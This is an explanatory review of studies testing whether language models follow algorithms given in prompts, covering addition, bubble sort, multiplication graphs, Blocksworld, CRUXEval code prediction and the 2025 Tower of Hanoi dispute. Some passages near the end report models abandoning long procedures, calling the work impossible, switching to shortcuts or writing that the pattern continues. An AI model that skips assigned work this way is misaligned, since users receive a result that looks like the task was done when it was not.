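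Mixing an algorithm with less formal reasoning worked poorly. In school word problems, a model has to decide what to add before adding it. When Zhou and colleagues put the full addition algorithm into some of the worked solutions and had the model use it, the model got worse at deciding what to add, an effect they call interference.

The solution was to use the same model with two separate prompts, one for solving the word problem and one for addition. Under the first prompt, the model marked any sum it needed. Software sent that sum to the model under the second prompt and returned the result without the working. On problems with large numbers, this raised the share of correct additions from 61.9% to 98.4% and of correct answers from 27.4% to 55.8%. But the share of solutions set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%, so even the markers seemed to interfere with setting up the problem.

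### Running out of room

The addition tests stopped at nineteen digits because Codex could handle only 8,000 tokens at a time, including the prompt. Repeating the state uses many tokens. Adding two n-digit numbers takes n steps, and the remaining digits that the model copies add up to n(n + 1). That is 30 digits for five-digit numbers and 380 for nineteen-digit numbers, not counting the growing answer and the surrounding words.

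Adding several numbers used up the context even faster, so many runs stopped before the end. Since each step contained the whole state, Zhou and colleagues could keep only the original prompt and the last completed step, then have the model continue from there. This recovered a good share of the unfinished runs, but accuracy stayed well below that of runs that fit in one pass. Sending each two-number addition to a separate prompt worked better, because only the result had to stay in the main context.

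### Loops made of text

In column addition, the number of digits determines the number of steps. But many programs contain loops that run until some condition holds, so the number of steps isn't known in advance. In March 2023, Jojic and colleagues, in *GPT is becoming a Turing machine*, described ways to make models of the GPT-3 family carry out such loops. They call the approach "iterations by regimenting self-attention" because it aims to control which parts of the text the model's attention selects at each step.

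One of their programs was bubble sort, which goes through a list comparing neighbours, swaps any pair in the wrong order and starts again until a pass needs no swaps. Their prompt contained one run of the algorithm in a rigid, repetitive format. This is what a run in that style looks like for the list 3, 1, 2:

```
State: list=[3 1 2], swaps=0, swapped=no
Is 3 < 1? No, so swap them.
State: list=[1 3 2], swaps=1, swapped=yes
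Is 3 < 2? No, so swap them.
State: list=[1 2 3], swaps=2, swapped=yes
swapped=yes, so start another pass.
State: list=[1 2 3], swaps=2, swapped=no
Is 1 < 2? Yes, so leave them.
State: list=[1 2 3], swaps=2, swapped=no
Is 2 < 3? Yes, so leave them.
State: list=[1 2 3], swaps=2, swapped=no
swapped=no, so stop.
```

The text the model writes controls the loop, without any outside software. After the model writes "swapped=yes", the pattern in the prompt makes "start another pass" the likely continuation, and that line makes a new round of comparisons likely. After it writes "swapped=no" at the end of a pass, it is likely to stop. The loop therefore depends on the model writing the correct value each time.

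Writing out the entire state at every step puts all the current values in one place, so the model is less likely to use an old one.

Jojic and colleagues also found that a prompt need not contain a complete run. Each state depends only on the one before, so a short fragment that goes from one state to the next is enough to show how a step works. They built prompts from up to about 25 unconnected fragments, which could illustrate rare cases that a single run might never reach. Such a prompt is close to a set of transition rules, with each rule given as an example.

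Their remaining technique used software to remove the earlier working each time the model completed a new state, leaving only the prompt and that state. Zhou and colleagues had done something similar when a run exceeded the context limit, but Jojic and colleagues made it part of the method. Removing the earlier working saves space and keeps the model from using outdated values. But the model then has no earlier record to consult, so if it writes a wrong state, every later step starts from the error.

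They tested the method on standard algorithms from computer science courses and programming interviews, as well as on logic puzzles. A demanding example is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of letters that appears in the same order in two strings, though not necessarily side by side. For "lion" and "loin" it has three letters, such as "lin". The usual algorithm fills in a table in which L(i, j) is the answer for the first i letters of one string and the first j letters of the other:

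L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if the ith and jth letters match  
L(i, j) = the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1) if they do not

Each cell in the table depends on earlier cells, and comparing two four-letter words already takes sixteen cells. On short strings, a GPT-3 model with a regimented prompt reached 93% accuracy. Without this kind of prompt, GPT-4, a much more capable model that OpenAI had released that month, scored only 49% and 69% in two tests.

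### The errors that remained

Repetition helps a model follow a procedure, but it can also lead the model into errors. Jojic and colleagues describe a model writing that "2<1 is true" because it was continuing a pattern in the text instead of comparing the numbers. This is an execution failure, since the instructions are clear about what the comparison means. It is also a side effect of the method, because a more uniform trace makes the model more likely to continue the pattern.

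Long, repetitive traces can also lead a model to skip steps. *Executing Natural Language-Described Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2024) builds on Jojic and colleagues' work with algorithms in plain English, using numbered steps and "goto" instructions for loops. The prompts include the first step of the run so that the model executes the instructions rather than rephrasing them. They also forbid skipping steps or writing "Repeat", "Continue" or an ellipsis in place of the working.

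The accuracy figures from 2022 and 2023 come from models that developers have since replaced. *Semantic Deception* (De Leeuw et al., 2025) describes plain five-digit addition as a simple task for leading models. This progress makes it harder to tell whether a model is following an algorithm in its prompt, because the model can often get the right answer without the algorithm.

In 2026, Barman and colleagues gave several open-weight models an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked for the state at each step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 came with a correct sequence of states. For the other 66, the model may have substituted a different method, or made errors in following the rule and still reached the right total. With the same rule, its accuracy fell to 39% at 35 digits.

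## Early tests of whether models follow the steps, 2023 and 2024

Zhou and colleagues had shown that a model could extend column addition from five digits to nineteen when its prompt spelled out every step. In 2023 and 2024, other researchers tested whether models learn a procedure from such demonstrations. Some gave models longer problems than those in the examples, and others made small changes to familiar programs. Accuracy usually fell sharply. None of these studies tested a reasoning model, and the drops in accuracy have several possible explanations.

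### Multiplication as a graph

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, represented each problem as a computation graph. Every value in the calculation is a node, and arrows lead to it from the values that went into it. For long multiplication, the basic operations are multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit, carrying and joining digits together. One way to lay out 7 × 49 is:

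| Layer | Values |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 9 = 63 and 7 × 4 = 28 |
| 2 | 63 gives the digit 3 and the carry 6 |
| 3 | 28 + 6 = 34 |
| 4 | 34 gives the digit 4 and the carry 3 |
| 5 | Joining 3, 4 and 3 gives 343 |

A node's layer is the length of the longest path to it from an input digit. The depth of the graph is its highest layer, which is five here. The average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, a rough measure of how many values the model has to handle at once. This graph has eleven nodes, including the three input digits, so its average parallelism is 2.2. Longer numbers produce larger graphs.

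In early 2023, without worked examples, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell almost to zero as the numbers grew towards five digits. Scratchpad examples improved GPT-4's accuracy for most problem sizes, but it still dropped to zero on the largest problems.

Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, the largest being three digits by three or four digits by two. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the same sizes and failed on larger ones. Training with scratchpads gave the same pattern. Some networks start to generalize only long after their accuracy has levelled off, so the team also continued training past that point, at a cost of $90,000, but GPT-3 still did not generalize to larger problems.

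As with Zaremba and Sutskever's sums, a model can get some digits of a product right without doing the whole calculation. Dziri and colleagues measured how much a set of input digits X reveals about an output digit Y:

(H(Y) − H(Y given X)) / H(Y)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If X is the last digit of each factor, the result for the product's last digit is 1, because those two digits determine it. The first digits of the factors give about 0.79 for the product's first digit but only about 0.09 for its second. The models got the first and last digits right much more often than the whole answer.

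### Local, propagated and restored errors

With a scratchpad, researchers can check every node. Dziri and colleagues define a local error as a step with correct inputs but a wrong result, such as 7 × 9 = 62. If the model then correctly takes 2 as the last digit of 62, it makes a propagation error, because the step is right but its input is wrong. They also found restoration errors, in which a wrong step produces the right value. For example, a model might write the carry as 5 instead of 6 and then write 28 + 5 = 34, which is the correct value because 28 + 6 = 34.

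Almost all values in the first layers were correct, but the share fell towards zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local errors. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models had memorized single steps but could not combine them. However, these figures are consistent with ordinary execution failures. A person who made one early slip in a long multiplication would produce the same pattern, since every later value that depends on the slip counts as a propagation error.

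The correct answers provide better evidence of substitution. On products of four digits by two, a size not included in the scratchpad training, 82.3% of correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. The model can't have got all those answers by following its working as written. Dziri and colleagues suggest that it had seen many of the products, but not the intermediate steps, in its original training text.

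They also found that the partial calculations behind correct answers appeared more often in the training data than those behind wrong answers. They took this as a sign that models piece together memorized fragments of calculations. But this is a correlation, and the most frequent calculations may also be the easiest.

### How small errors add up

*Faith and Fate* also contains a mathematical argument that long procedures will fail. Suppose a model applies the same step repeatedly and gets it wrong with probability ε. After a mistake, it returns to the correct value by luck with probability at most c. If s(n) is the chance that the value is correct after n steps, then

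s(n) ≤ (1 − ε − c) × s(n − 1) + c

When c is zero, the chance of success after n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so an error rate ε of 1% per step leaves a 37% chance after 100 steps. When c is above zero, the upper bound on s(n) levels off at c/(c + ε), which is close to zero if lucky recoveries are much rarer than errors.

The argument applies to anything that makes mistakes at a fixed rate, including a careful person working by hand. It also does not establish how soon failure comes. If the error rate is 0.1% per step instead of 1%, the chance of success takes 1,000 steps to fall to 37%. A model that checks its work can also recover from mistakes without relying on luck.

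### Prompts from general to specific

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested how similar worked examples must be to a new problem to help a model solve it. The tests used Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise in which the solver moves blocks one at a time into a target arrangement. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order given.

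The examples showed how to build stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems involved up to twenty blocks. The table gives accuracy on 261 of these simple problems, with the prompts ordered from general to specific.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| What makes any plan valid, with the state before and after each move | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
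| An algorithm for all of Blocksworld: put every block on the table, then build | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| An algorithm only for building one stack from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

An even narrower prompt covered only stacks in alphabetical order, where the model could keep adding the next letter. With every prompt, accuracy dropped drastically as the stacks grew, and the examples helped only with stacks of a few blocks. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every problem.

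Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns in the examples and had not learned a general algorithm. They also stressed that only very specific prompts helped, but their figures support this less clearly. The algorithm for all of Blocksworld helped GPT-4 almost as much as the narrower one, and it helped Claude 3 Opus more. The prompt about valid plans explains how to check a plan but not how to find one, so it does not supply a program. The two prompts that did supply a program worked much better than the rest.

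The results on tall stacks are stronger evidence against the idea that a model will succeed once the instructions are complete. Both algorithms work for any number of blocks, and a person who understood either could build a stack of twenty. The models may not have learned the general rule from short examples, or they may have learned it and made mistakes applying it. Falling accuracy on longer problems is consistent with both explanations.

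### Perfect single steps and wrong answers

Stechly and colleagues used arithmetic to try to tell whether models fail on long problems because errors accumulate or because they haven't learned the algorithm. They gave GPT-4-Turbo bracketed expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), in which every intermediate result is a whole number from 1 to 9, so only 118 different single operations can occur. GPT-4-Turbo and four other models got all 118 right when tested on them separately, yet GPT-4-Turbo still failed on long expressions. Stechly and colleagues inferred that accumulated errors could not be the cause, so the model must have failed to learn the algorithm.

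Getting the 118 sums right does not show that a model can simplify a long expression, because the model must also find the innermost brackets and copy everything else correctly. Copying was the main source of error in Zhou and colleagues' long additions. Sinha and colleagues later found that models with nearly perfect accuracy on the first step of a task became less accurate as the run went on, even though the prompt contained the plan and all the facts they needed. A model that is always right on an isolated step may still get the fiftieth step of a run wrong.

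Another task was to join the last letters of the words in a list. On longer lists, GPT-4-Turbo tended to write the right letters in the wrong order or the wrong number of times. Stechly and colleagues thought the model was imitating the style of a correct answer, but a model that had lost track of its position in the list could make the same mistakes.

Accuracy held up much better when the model had to track whether a coin was heads or tails after a series of people had flipped it or left it alone. It was perfect for up to four people and did not fall below 90% until there were 31. The model has to track only one fact in this task, whereas the string of letters grows with every word.

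### Predicting what a short program returns

Code specifies a procedure completely, whereas worked examples may leave part of it open. In output prediction, a task Zaremba and Sutskever set in 2014, a model receives a function f and an input x and has to state f(x). *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this, built from 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. It also includes input prediction, in which the model receives f and an output y and has to find any x for which f(x) = y. Input prediction requires the model to work backwards rather than only execute the program.

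A language model, Code Llama 34B, wrote the functions. Gu and colleagues kept those that a good programmer could work through in about a minute without taking notes. This is one of them, with the names changed:

```
def extend(items):
    n = len(items)
    for i in range(1 - n, 0):
        items.append(items[i])
    return items
```

In Python, items[-4] means the fourth item from the end. For the input [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], i takes the values −4, −3, −2 and −1, and the list grows each time:

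```
i = -4   append 6   [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6]
i = -3   append 3   [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3]
i = -2   append 6   [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6]
i = -1   append 6   [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6]
```

GPT-4 answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1]. That would be correct if the program copied the last four items of the original list, but the end of the list moves whenever the list grows.

When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 63% of outputs and 67% of inputs right. A chain of thought raised these scores to 82% and 75%. The larger gain on outputs makes sense, because a model can predict an output by working through the program one line at a time. The best open models, answering directly, scored 44% on outputs and 47% on inputs.

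Models that wrote code well did not always execute it well. WizardCoder 34B, a version of Code Llama with additional training, scored 73.2% on a test of writing short functions, up from the original's 53.7%, but did not do significantly better than the original on CRUXEval. Gu and colleagues also trained Code Llama on nearly 140,000 examples similar to those in CRUXEval. Accuracy levelled off below 70%, even though half of the examples used CRUXEval's own functions with different inputs or outputs.

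Some of GPT-4's errors suggest that it relied on what code usually does. One function takes two strings, called "prefix" and "s", and removes s from the start of prefix, the reverse of what the names suggest. GPT-4 consistently removed prefix from the start of s, even when it wrote out its reasoning. Gu and colleagues think the variable name may have misled it.

Scores on CRUXEval have since risen almost to the maximum, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reaching 99% on output prediction. *CWM* (2025) describes a model trained on execution traces and reports that this training probably helps too. The model did better still when it reasoned before answering. Some newer tests also check intermediate results. The test in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalizes a model for getting a question right after missing an earlier question that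 the later one depends on.

### Simulating code or recognizing it

In *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at the difference between executing a program and recognizing it. They began with straight-line programs, which have no branches or loops. Each had 10 to 50 instructions, such as "a1 += a2" and "a0 = a2", in a random combination that a model could not have memorized.

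GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B were reliable on these programs, while three of the other models could not handle even short ones. Nearly all of GPT-4's mistakes came when it gave a final result without a trace. In one exception, the program doubled a3 from 10 to 20, copied it into a4 and later changed a3 again. GPT-4 applied some of the later changes to a3 before copying it, so it answered that the final value of a4 was 22 instead of 20.

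Models could take shortcuts on loops. With n = 10, a loop inside another loop runs its innermost line 100 times, and a third level makes that 1,000. Accuracy fell most beyond two levels. GPT-4 did much better than Llama 3 on the deeper loops and wrote less text, apparently because it worked out the total effect without going through every round, for example by adding 20 once instead of adding 2 ten times. La Malfa and colleagues then told the models to simulate each instruction and report the trace. This made GPT-4 less accurate on nested loops than it had been when it skipped steps.

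Sorting is a poor test of execution, since every correct sorting algorithm returns the same list. With the longest lists, of 40 numbers, GPT-3.5 stopped simulating the algorithm and wrote the sorted list directly, often correctly, which La Malfa and colleagues call a "lazy execution regime". GPT-4 kept simulating on long lists. Both models sometimes left out one copy of a repeated number. For example, one list contained 58 four times, but the output contained it only three times.

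The clearest evidence of substitution comes from pairs of similar programs. La Malfa and colleagues made a small change to each of five well-known algorithms that altered the result but not the length or complexity. They also removed function names that would have identified the algorithms. One pair computed the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, and the Padovan sequence, which adds the numbers two and three places back. For n = 10, the first program returns 55 and the second returns 12.

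GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were accurate on the well-known algorithms but much less accurate on the altered ones. If they had executed both line by line, they should have done about equally well. Telling them to simulate every instruction almost always improved their results on the altered programs, but only slightly.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got one altered sorting program wrong every time. With shorter names, its central lines are:

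```
v[j] = max(v[j], v[j+1])
v[j+1] = min(v[j], v[j+1])
```

La Malfa and colleagues describe this as a more convoluted way of swapping two numbers to sort a list in descending order, but the first line overwrites the smaller number before the second line can use it, so the list 1, 2 becomes 2, 2. A model that recognized the program as a sort and returned 2, 1 would be wrong, even though it had correctly guessed the programmer's intent.

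The same researchers also compared code with plain words by presenting exchanges of goods between two people both as a description and as a program. GPT-3.5 did better with the code and GPT-4 with the words, but GPT-4 did best when told to simulate the code line by line. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) extends this comparison to more kinds of program, including nested loops and sorting.

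### What later models changed

Dziri and colleagues argued that generating text one token at a time was a fundamental obstacle that written steps could not remove. Later models can follow much longer procedures by writing more steps. In Sinha and colleagues' task of looking up numbers and adding them, DeepSeek-V3 could not execute even four steps without a chain of thought. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, could execute more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

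However, reasoning models still struggle with problems that need certain algorithms. *AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on over 3,000 new problems. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale solved 92% of those that needed simple methods such as brute-force search, but only 49% of those that needed methods such as dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the answers to smaller overlapping problems. The models had to choose the algorithm themselves, so they may have failed at planning rather than execution.

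## The Tower of Hanoi dispute of June 2025

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with the algorithm in the prompt, so the models didn't have to choose one. The models failed at about the same puzzle size with the algorithm as without it. The researchers took this as evidence that reasoning models have trouble following logical steps as well as finding them.

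Critics soon replied that the experiment had measured other limits, such as how much text a model can write. They were right about some of the larger puzzles, which Shojaee and colleagues removed in a revised version. But limits on output length do not explain why the models already failed at eight disks. A more serious weakness of the experiment is that the prompt gave the model the algorithm but did not require the model to use it.

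### The puzzle

The French mathematician Édouard Lucas invented the Tower of Hanoi in 1883, according to *Shortest paths in the Tower of Hanoi graph and finite automata* (Romik, 2008). The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start stacked on one peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

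The largest disk can move only when all the others are on the spare peg. The solver must therefore move n − 1 disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves for n disks, then

M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

Since M(1) is 1, the next values are 3, 7 and 15, and in general M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each new disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Eight disks take 255 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take more than a million. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* notes that untrained people find it hard to solve the puzzle with more than six disks.

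The puzzle suits a test of execution because every move is simple and researchers can make the run as long as they like. Its drawback is that the algorithm and the solutions for small stacks are widely available online, so a model can recall them.

### The Apple experiment

Shojaee and colleagues asked models for a complete list of moves, in which [1, 0, 2] means "move disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2". A simulator checked every move and accepted any legal route to the goal, however long. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The researchers took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens for the Claude and DeepSeek models.

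Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run as a reasoning model, was almost perfect with five disks but almost always failed with eight. Other reasoning models followed the same pattern. As the puzzle grew, they wrote more reasoning until they approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, then wrote less.

For the test with a supplied algorithm, the researchers added pseudocode to the end of the same prompt. In shortened form it reads:

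```
Solve(n, source, target, auxiliary):
    if n is 1:
        move the top disk from source to target
        return
    Solve(n-1, source, auxiliary, target)
    move the top disk from source to target
    Solve(n-1, auxiliary, target, source)
```

Putting the algorithm in the prompt did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and the collapse came at roughly the same number of disks. The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2025), in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"*, read the graphs as showing a gain of one disk in some cases. Shojaee and colleagues found the result surprising because working out a solution should take much more computation than carrying out a given one. Mirzadeh likewise told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, that a model given the algorithm only has to follow the steps. Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* quotes the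 remark.

Goedecke wasn't surprised that supplying the algorithm didn't help, since a model that has already learned it gains nothing from being shown it again. This is a good reason not to expect an improvement, but if the models had already learned the algorithm, they failed to carry it out in both versions of the test.

### Where the first errors came

The simulator also recorded the first illegal move in each answer. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40 or 50. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. Shojaee and colleagues called this inconsistent, since a model that applies one method should not fail sooner just because the full solution is longer.

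The puzzle's structure strengthens their point. The shortest solution for twelve disks begins by moving the top ten to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are exactly the ten-disk solution. That solution begins with all 255 moves of the eight-disk one. A model working through the shortest solution would write the same opening for all three sizes, so an error before move 50 could not be due to harder moves.

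Errors accumulating at a constant rate don't fully explain the collapse either. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, objected that the Apple paper did not compare its results with the decline that accumulated errors alone would produce. But an extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which at a constant error rate only squares the chance of success. Marcus puts Claude's accuracy at less than 80% with seven disks and almost zero with eight. Even if it was only 60% with seven, a constant error rate would predict 36% with eight.

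The larger puzzles therefore seem to have made the models work differently from the start. The evidence is thin, with 25 samples per size and large variation between runs. The first-error data also cover two puzzles for which the researchers supplied no algorithm, so the data appear to describe attempts made without the pseudocode.

Random sampling was not the main cause of the collapse. When the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, it collapsed at eight disks. With random sampling, it still solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine.

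### What the pseudocode requires

The supplied algorithm is recursive, meaning it calls itself. To move three disks, it first calls itself to move two, and that call first calls itself to move one. Whoever runs it must remember every unfinished call and where to resume it. A computer keeps this information in a call stack, which grows when a call begins and shrinks when one ends.

The puzzle also has an iterative solution, which repeats one simple rule:

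- On odd-numbered moves, move disk 1 to the next peg in a fixed cycle. The cycle is 0, 2, 1 for an odd number of disks and 0, 1, 2 for an even number.
- On even-numbered moves, make the only legal move that does not involve disk 1.

Both methods produce the same seven moves for three disks. In the table, "2: 0→1" stands for an unfinished call to move two disks from peg 0 to peg 1, and the last column lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top.

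| Move | Unfinished calls in the recursive method | Reason in the iterative method | Pegs 0 / 1 / 2 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk 1, 0→2 | 3: 0→2, 2: 0→1, 1: 0→2 | Next peg in the cycle | 3 2 / – / 1 |
| Disk 2, 0→1 | 3: 0→2, 2: 0→1 | Only other legal move | 3 / 2 / 1 |
| Disk 1, 2→1 | 3: 0→2, 2: 0→1, 1: 2→1 | Next peg in the cycle | 3 / 2 1 / – |
| Disk 3, 0→2 | 3: 0→2 | Only other legal move | – / 2 1 / 3 |
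| Disk 1, 1→0 | 3: 0→2, 2: 1→2, 1: 1→0 | Next peg in the cycle | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| Disk 2, 1→2 | 3: 0→2, 2: 1→2 | Only other legal move | 1 / – / 3 2 |
| Disk 1, 0→2 | 3: 0→2, 2: 1→2, 1: 0→2 | Next peg in the cycle | – / – / 3 2 1 |

The iterative method needs only the current contents of the pegs, the direction of the cycle and whether the next move is odd- or even-numbered. The recursive method needs the contents of the pegs and the call stack, which can hold ten unfinished calls when there are ten disks. The required answer was a bare list of moves, with no place for the stack. A model could have written the stack out in its reasoning, but the prompt required only that the reasoning include the complete list of moves for any solution under consideration.

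The pseudocode even adds work by requiring the model to look up the top disk on the source peg before each move, although the disk that moves in a call for n disks is always disk n.

The 2026 conference paper *Improving Reachability on Reasoning Puzzles* supports the suspicion that the form of the algorithm matters. It compares general-purpose methods, which need more recursion and memory, with simple ones that exploit the regular structure of puzzles like Hanoi. Both ordinary and reasoning models were substantially more accurate when given a simple method, and their accuracy collapsed at larger puzzle sizes than without it. The Apple result therefore does not extend to every algorithm that a prompt might supply.

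The prompt's wording is a separate problem. The prompt included pseudocode followed by a statement that the model "can use this algorithm as a scratchpad" for solving the puzzle, which allowed the model to use the algorithm but didn't require it. A model that ignored the pseudocode and wrote down moves from memory would still have complied with the prompt. The experiment shows that offering the algorithm didn't help, but it doesn't show that the models tried to follow the algorithm and could not.

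### A second puzzle with a search algorithm

In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues added a test on a less familiar puzzle, Checker Jumping, to answer the objection that models already know the Hanoi algorithm. Red checkers start on the left of a row and blue ones on the right, with one empty space between them. A checker can slide forward into the space or jump over one checker of the other colour, and the two colours have to change places. With N checkers of each colour, this takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. The supplied pseudocode again made little difference.

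This pseudocode gives the model much poorer steps to follow. It tries every possible move from left to right and backs up when it gets stuck, rather than stating which move to make next. It also calls a function, TryMove, without defining it, so the model has to infer that TryMove makes the move and continues the search from the new position.

Even on that reading, the search makes wrong moves almost immediately. With two checkers of each colour, it goes from RR_BB to R_RBB and then to _RRBB, where no checker can move. It makes fourteen moves and takes back six to find the eight-move solution. A person who knew the puzzle would do better to ignore the pseudocode. The test therefore compares finding a solution with running a longer search for one, so a lack of improvement is weak evidence about whether models can execute a prescribed sequence.

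### Did the models run out of room?

The most widely shared reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by Alex Lawsen, who worked at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy. It argued that the models had reached, or expected to reach, their output limit. This argument depends on how many tokens each move takes. The corrected version assumes ten, as does the table, after a check with OpenAI's tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens.

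| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 |

A budget of 64,000 tokens is enough to list the moves for twelve disks but not for thirteen. Even at the eight tokens per move that Khan and colleagues assume, thirteen disks require 65,528 tokens. The objection was therefore correct for the largest puzzles. The first version of the Apple paper went up to twenty disks, and no model could have listed all the moves for that size within the budget. Shojaee and colleagues later removed all sizes above twelve.

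The objection fails by a wide margin at eight disks, where the list of moves takes about 4% of the token budget. Khan and colleagues point out that reasoning used 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately difficult puzzles, but this would still leave at least 44,000. If a model used 50 tokens of working per move and then wrote the final list at ten tokens per move, it would need about 15,300 tokens for eight disks. Even ten disks would just fit, at 61,380.

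Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, repeated the basic experiment with puzzles of up to eight disks and a limit of 30,000 tokens. Accuracy still collapsed, even though no answer reached the limit. This is direct evidence against the explanation that the collapse came from answers being cut off. They ran each test only once, so their exact scores are unreliable.

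### Corrections on both sides

Lawsen had first calculated a much lower limit by assuming that a model writes out all the moves so far at every step. The number of tokens then grows with the square of the number of moves, and a 64,000-token budget runs out at six or seven disks. Readers pointed out that models do not write this way. The first version also stated five tokens per move but used a formula that implied ten. In the revision, Lawsen corrects both errors and concedes that the models' accuracy collapsed well before the limit. The conclusion is the same, but Lawsen now argues that models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have.

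The comment's first version listed the AI model Claude Opus as lead author. The trade publication RCR Wireless wrongly attributed the comment to the company Anthropic in *Anthropic fires back*, and later corrected the article. The blogger Tim Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes a later post in which Lawsen says the comment was meant as satire and admits to having "messed up". Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed the comment as an error-ridden joke.

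That dismissal went too far, because one of the objections exposed a serious mistake in the Apple paper. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but Shojaee and colleagues had tested those cases and marked every model wrong for failing them. They dropped those cases in the revision. They also noted that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only eleven moves.

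### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked models to write a Lua function that prints the solution for fifteen disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for precise figures.

The result shows that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could run it, because a Lua interpreter would carry out the 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues had supplied the algorithm so that knowing it would not be the obstacle. Models have seen this few-line function many times, and writing it lets them skip executing the moves, which is the part of the task they failed.

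Khan and colleagues, at the drug company Pfizer, objected that the experiment forced a model to write out thousands of steps that it would normally hand to a computer. Their own tests used River Crossing, not Hanoi. Without tools, o4-mini sometimes labeled a solvable case with five pairs "logically impossible", but with a Python interpreter it solved a case with twenty pairs and a boat that held four. GPT-4o had the same tool but ran a faulty method and returned an invalid answer.

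For a user who needs the puzzle solved, a code interpreter is the sensible choice. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they wanted to measure how well a model carries out logical steps itself, which a test with a code interpreter would not measure. The two sides were answering different questions, and only the one studied by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concerns models acting as interpreters.

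### Did the models avoid the work?

Goedecke's explanation fits the early errors better. When he gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disk puzzle, it wrote in its reasoning that 1,023 moves were needed and that "generating all those moves manually is impossible", then searched for a shortcut. With fewer disks, it wrote that the task would be tedious but worked through the moves. Goedecke concluded that beyond eight or nine disks the test no longer measures whether a model can work through the sequence, because the model does not attempt it.

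Lawsen cites a similar example from another user's replication, in which a model stopped its list partway and said that the pattern continues. Giving up on the full sequence would also explain the decline in models' reasoning on large puzzles. Khan and colleagues compare this decline to a person stopping when they see that a task is hopeless.

If this is right, the models still failed to run the program, whether they stopped early or substituted a shortcut, but the remedy is different. A model that can't keep track of the disks needs a better way to record its state, whereas one that abandons long lists might need only different training or a firmer prompt. Goedecke expected either to work, but he tested few cases and could read the reasoning of only one model.

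### Taking the puzzle a few moves at a time

If the length of the list were the only obstacle, models should succeed when they write only a short part of it. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on three to ten disks, with ten trials at each size. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves. The next prompt started from where the model had left the disks.

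Gemini still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks. The amount it wrote per prompt also dropped on the largest puzzles, even though each answer was short. This counts against the idea that models fail only because they must produce a long list. It doesn't fully rule out Goedecke's explanation, because the model could still see how many disks there were and might have looked for a shortcut.

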